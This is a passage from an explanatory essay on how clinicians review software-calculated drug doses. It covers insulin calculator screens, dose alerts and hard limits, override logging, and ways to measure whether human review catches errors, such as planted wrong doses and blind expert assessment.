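Physical quantities work best when people can picture them. Few prescribers know at a glance whether 6,160 mg is too much, but anyone can see that 38½ tablets is strange. Volumes hardly help with insulin because they are too small to picture. Ten units of the standard strength is 0.1 ml, and 7 units is 0.07 ml. For an insulin drip, it would be more useful to state how long the syringe will last. Fifty units last nearly 17 hours at 3 units an hour, but less than three hours at 18. The screen should show the quantity when the doctor orders the drug, because later reviewers may assume that someone has already checked it.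 People can still miss an error when the quantity is easy to picture, as happened with the nurse who collected 32 vials of phenytoin.

Telling users what the software leaves out directs them to the facts that only they can supply. Bell and colleagues cite usability principles for medication alerts that include helping users understand a system's limitations. A general reminder to use judgement is unlikely to do this, because general warnings worked poorly in the experiments with wrong advice. "This dose does not allow for exercise or illness" is more specific, but users may also stop noticing it after a week. A question forces more attention if it has no default answer. The questions in the New Zealand warfarin program had default answers.

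### Asking for reasons

Two American studies tested whether clinicians prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics when they are asked to justify them. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes the pilot's method. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a cold or similar infection, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a written justification, which would go into the patient's record for other clinicians to see. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the order, no justification was needed.

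The pilot found no clear effect, but it was small. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports an odds ratio of 0.98 for the pilot, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29, which is consistent with a large benefit or a large harm. In the bigger follow-up study, the intervention cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points.

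Doctors may give more useful reasons for overriding an alert when they expect someone to read them. The eye specialist who always typed "Benefit outweighs risk" apparently expected nobody to read it. At Phoenix Children's, a hospital in Arizona, a doctor who overrides a dose alert must give a reason, and the software sends it to the pharmacist who checks the order, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. The pharmacist can then see what the doctor intended. But a pharmacist who reads a confident explanation might drop a correct objection, so it would be safer for the pharmacist to work out the dose before reading the reason.

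This method is riskier for dose changes than for antibiotics. Making it harder to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold does little harm because the drug is usually unnecessary, but a patient may need the changed dose. If changing a dose means typing a sentence and accepting the calculated dose takes one tap, a tired reviewer will accept more bad doses. Letting reviewers choose from a short list of common reasons, such as "feeding stopped", reduces the effort. The software could also ask for a reason after a small random share of accepted doses, so that accepting is not always less work.

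### Warnings and hard limits

A Dutch trial in nine intensive care units, one of the studies in Bell and colleagues' review, limited drug interaction alerts to high-risk combinations. After adjustment for patient differences, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per drug administration. Four of the nine units had no drug interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may come from introducing alerts rather than from limiting them.

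The relevance of warnings may matter more than their number. *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts* (Balasuriya, Vyles and colleagues, 2017) describes a children's intensive care service that replaced its old dose warnings, which were often irrelevant, with soft and hard limits. The alert rate rose from 0.3% to 3.4%, but the share of alerted orders that staff sent unchanged fell from 90% under the old system to 66% for soft alerts under the new one. The 90% figure comes from only 30 alerts.

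Some alerts need to be fixed before designers consider how to display them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two hospitals in Riyadh, mentions that a dose alert can appear when a doctor combines tablets of different strengths to make up 9 mg of warfarin. The software should add up the tablet strengths first and check the total.

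Hard limits had a stronger effect in Balasuriya and colleagues' study. Staff cancelled 64% of the orders that triggered one, reduced the dose in 29% and sent 7% unchanged, so they could evidently bypass the block. Comparing hard limits with soft alerts exaggerates the effect of blocking, because hard limits presumably caught more extreme doses, which staff would have been more willing to change anyway. Cancelling an order also doesn't always correct the problem, since the patient may still need the drug.

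The wider evidence for dose range checks is weaker than it looks. Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect of these checks in seven studies. Six reported an improvement, but all six were before-and-after comparisons or studies of a trend over time. The only randomised trial found no effect.

A hospital can use its own records to decide what "almost never right" means. If none of about 3,000 correct past orders for a drug exceeded a proposed limit, the hospital can be 95% confident that the limit would block fewer than 1 in 1,000 correct orders. This assumes future patients resemble past ones. Many drugs will never have 3,000 orders, so a pharmacist has to set their limits by judgement.

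### Redesigning the 7-unit insulin screen

In the example from the first section, a user with a glucose of 200 mg/dL is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and needs 7 units. The user types 90 g by mistake, so the calculator recommends 10 units. The table compares a bare review screen with one that follows the principles above.

| | Bare screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended dose | 10 units | 10 units |
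| Carbohydrate | Not shown | **90 g. Your dinners are usually 36 to 84 g.** |
| Glucose | Not shown | 200 mg/dL, 3 minutes ago. Target 110. |
| Insulin still active | Not shown | 1 unit, already subtracted |
| How the dose adds up | Not shown | 9 for food + 2 for glucose − 1 still active |
| Settings | Not shown | 1 unit covers 10 g and lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL |
| Last dinner | Not shown | 60 g, 6 units |
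| Not included | Not shown | Exercise and illness |
| Choices | Confirm, cancel | Correct the carbohydrate, change the dose, confirm, cancel |

On the bare screen, the user could find the mistake only by working backwards from the dose to the carbohydrate. The redesigned screen shows the wrong carbohydrate entry in bold next to the normal range, and the 9 units for food are another sign that the entry is wrong. The first button corrects the carbohydrate, because changing the dose to 7 would leave the wrong amount in the record and mislead whoever later adjusts the settings.

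The normal range comes from the user's own history. Suppose recent dinners follow a bell curve with an average of 60 g and a standard deviation of 12 g. Highlighting anything above 84 g, two standard deviations over the average, catches the 90 g entry but also flags about 2.3% of correct entries, or eight dinners a year. If the user makes a mistake like this at one dinner in 200, fewer than one in five of these warnings will be real. That seems tolerable when responding to a warning takes one tap.

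The review would miss a smaller error, such as typing 80 g instead of 60 g. That error adds 2 units of insulin, enough in theory to take glucose 90 mg/dL below the target. Lowering the threshold to 78 g would catch it but would also flag about 24 correct dinner entries a year. Most people would probably accept that many false alarms for insulin, but not for something less dangerous in overdose, such as most vitamins.

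A warning based on the dose alone would be less sensitive than one based on the carbohydrate entry, because the dose also varies with glucose. If glucose before dinner has a standard deviation of 60 mg/dL, the correction has a standard deviation of about 1.3 units. Combined with 1.2 units for the meal dose, this gives the total dose a standard deviation of about 1.8 units. The 30 extra grams are 2.5 standard deviations above the normal entry, but the three extra units are only 1.7 above the normal dose, so only the entry exceeds the two-standard-deviation threshold.

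Fixed limits on entries wouldn't help much either, since a dinner can contain 90 g of carbohydrate, but they are still worth having to catch impossible values. Of the 46 apps that Huckvale and colleagues tested in 2013, 11 flagged extreme entries with a message or a colour, and only one refused to calculate.

The new screen also has weaknesses. A new user has no history, and someone who overestimates every meal will have a misleading history. The warning may also frighten a user who really is eating 90 g into taking 7 units, which would leave glucose around 245 mg/dL. An outdated correction factor would not trigger a warning, though a user who reads the settings line might notice it.

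The screen is an illustration, and people may not use it as intended. Omnipod users saw the wrong number on two screens, and some may have confirmed it anyway. A manufacturer could test the design by giving each participant one mistyped meal on either the old screen or the new one. If half the users caught the error on the old screen and 70% on the new one, testing about 90 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

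### Time, authority and practice

Reviewers need time to read even a good screen. If a nurse spends 30 seconds on each of the 209 daily insulin doses in the 20-bed unit, the reviews take about 1.7 hours a day, and at two minutes each they take about seven. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that human review is not enough when clinicians lack the time to question the output or can't reliably detect errors. A hospital that can't spare seven hours could reserve the longer check for doses with unusual inputs or large changes. It should then acknowledge that the other doses are close to automatic and require the same evidence for them as for an automatic system.

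The person at the screen can't correct every kind of fault. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, someone looks for patterns over a longer period and changes the software, its settings or the way people work. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. A mistyped meal belongs to the first layer and an outdated correction factor to the second. A supplier's failure to repair a known decimal-point fault belongs to the third. Each layer needs a named person with the authority to act. Otherwise a nurse may have to correct doses from the same bad setting every night for a month.

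Staff also need the authority to disagree with a calculated dose. A junior nurse should be able to pause a dose without first proving that it is wrong, and the person the nurse calls should be able to decide what to do about it.

Reviewers can practise on doses that trainers know are wrong. The errors should include small ones as well as absurd ones, because the wrong doses most likely to be missed look plausible. Reviewers should also be told afterwards which errors they missed, as the participants in the heart-sound experiment never were. The case for this training rests on judgement, and earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by letting people experience failures had little success. The training may do more to identify weak reviewers and weak screens than to improve them.

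Staff also need to be able to dose without the software. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from handover, in which people take over when a system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. A nurse who has only ever confirmed rates may spot a bad one and still not know what to give instead. Staff do have to take over in practice. In LOGIC-2, about one patient in ten went more than eight hours without the software. One remedy is to ask staff to write down their own rate for perhaps one dose in 20 before they see the recommendation. This takes some extra time, but it keeps them in practice and records what they would have done alone.

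### Watching the system after launch

Dosing software can get worse without anyone changing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists shifts in patients, clinical practice, devices and incoming data as causes, and recommends tracking missing values, performance in different groups of patients and override rates. For example, a new tube feed with more sugar might raise glucose across a whole ward. If nurses who used to lower an insulin program's recommended rate suddenly start raising it, someone should investigate the same day.

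A jump in overrides can also mean that the display is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened the record, and they were right to dismiss it. Override rates for that alert also depended on the number of patients and how ill they were, so comparing a quiet ward with a busy one could be unfair.

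A change in the override rate is a useful warning sign, but the rate itself is a poor measure of quality. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, a trial with 16 hospital patients, physicians adopted 90.2% of an AI's insulin recommendations. In the larger Shanghai trial by Ying and colleagues, physicians adopted almost all of another program's recommendations. The difference doesn't show which program was better.

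Asking staff is not much better. Physicians in the Shanghai trial rated their software 4.4 out of 5 for safety, but only ten answered. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, 17 participants judged how effective their own hospital's alerts were. Eight were negative, seven neutral and two positive, and none offered evidence.

### Measuring whether review works

The break-even formula from the first section shows what to measure instead.

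| Quantity | How to estimate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the share of recommended doses that are wrong | Blind judgement of a random sample | Rare errors need a large sample |
| *d*, the share of wrong doses that reviewers repair | Planted wrong doses | Staff may realise it is a test |
| *f*, the share of right doses that reviewers spoil | Blind judgement of changed doses | Assessors weren't at the bedside |
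| *B* and *C*, the harm averted and the harm done | Size and direction of each change, and the patient's next results | Harder patients get more changes |

A dose review should keep a log of the inputs, the recommended dose, the dose the reviewer approved, the dose the patient received, any reason given and the next test results. The log should also record corrections to inputs, so that entry errors caught before the dose was accepted are included in the count of errors caught.

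Counting clicks can overstate both how often doctors reject an alert and how often they follow it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about blood pressure drugs for people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, but often because they wanted to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first. They signed only about a third of the ready-made orders they accepted. The researchers also looked at eight orders that went through but that doctors later cancelled as errors. Patients had pointed out the problem in four of them.

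Doctors may also follow a warning and later reverse that decision. Because many did, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted an alert as overridden if the doctor placed the identical order for the same patient within 48 hours. A dosing log needs a similar rule, so that it records an override when a reviewer accepts a lower rate and restores the old one an hour later.

Experts should then judge a sample of doses without knowing where each came from. For a changed dose, the assessor would see the patient's data as they stood at the time and two unlabelled doses, and would rate both before learning what happened next. In *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) describe similar radiotherapy studies, in which doctors rated outlines of organs and tumours without knowing whether a person or a program had drawn them. They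 recommend a five-point scale and point out that assessors often lack information they would normally have, such as the findings of a physical examination. In a dose review, this lack of information would count unfairly against a nurse who changed a rate because of something she saw. The log should therefore include her reason, edited to remove any clue to which dose was hers.

Assessors also need to agree with each other. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, two people reviewed 300 overrides and a third settled disagreements. None of them knew the individual prescribers' override rates. The first two agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Assessors may agree less on doses than on yes-or-no questions about a drug, especially in sepsis.

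That study deliberately took 200 of its 300 cases from frequent overriders, which is efficient, but the results need to be weighted by each group's share of all overrides. Suppose 60% of frequent overriders' decisions are sound, as are 90% of everyone else's. The raw sample would put the overall rate of sound decisions at 70%, but if frequent overriders make only a fifth of all overrides, the true rate is 84%.

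Accepted doses need checking too, because they include the errors that reviewers missed. In the first section's illustration, about 0.5% of doses were still wrong after review because reviewers had accepted them, so a random sample of 300 accepted doses would contain one or two errors. Reviewers of the log will find more by focusing on unusual inputs and sharp changes from the previous dose, as long as they apply the same correction.

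A hospital can measure reviewers' vigilance directly by planting errors. If a program made one recommendation in 200 deliberately wrong, the 20-bed unit would see about one planted error a day. After 100 planted errors, the hospital would know its catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The software must withdraw each planted dose before it reaches the patient, whatever the reviewer does, and then show the real recommendation. If that safeguard isn't completely reliable, the hospital should run the test in a simulator. Even when the safeguard works, each planted dose takes staff time and may make staff suspicious of good advice, so the hospital should also check whether staff start changing more correct doses.

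Patients' later results add to the record but can't replace blind judgement, because a well-chosen dose can be followed by a bad reading. Comparing results after accepted and changed doses also has the same flaw as the warfarin registries. Where the calculated dose and the reviewer's dose are both reasonable and patients consent, assigning one of the two at random, as suggested for warfarin, would avoid this flaw.
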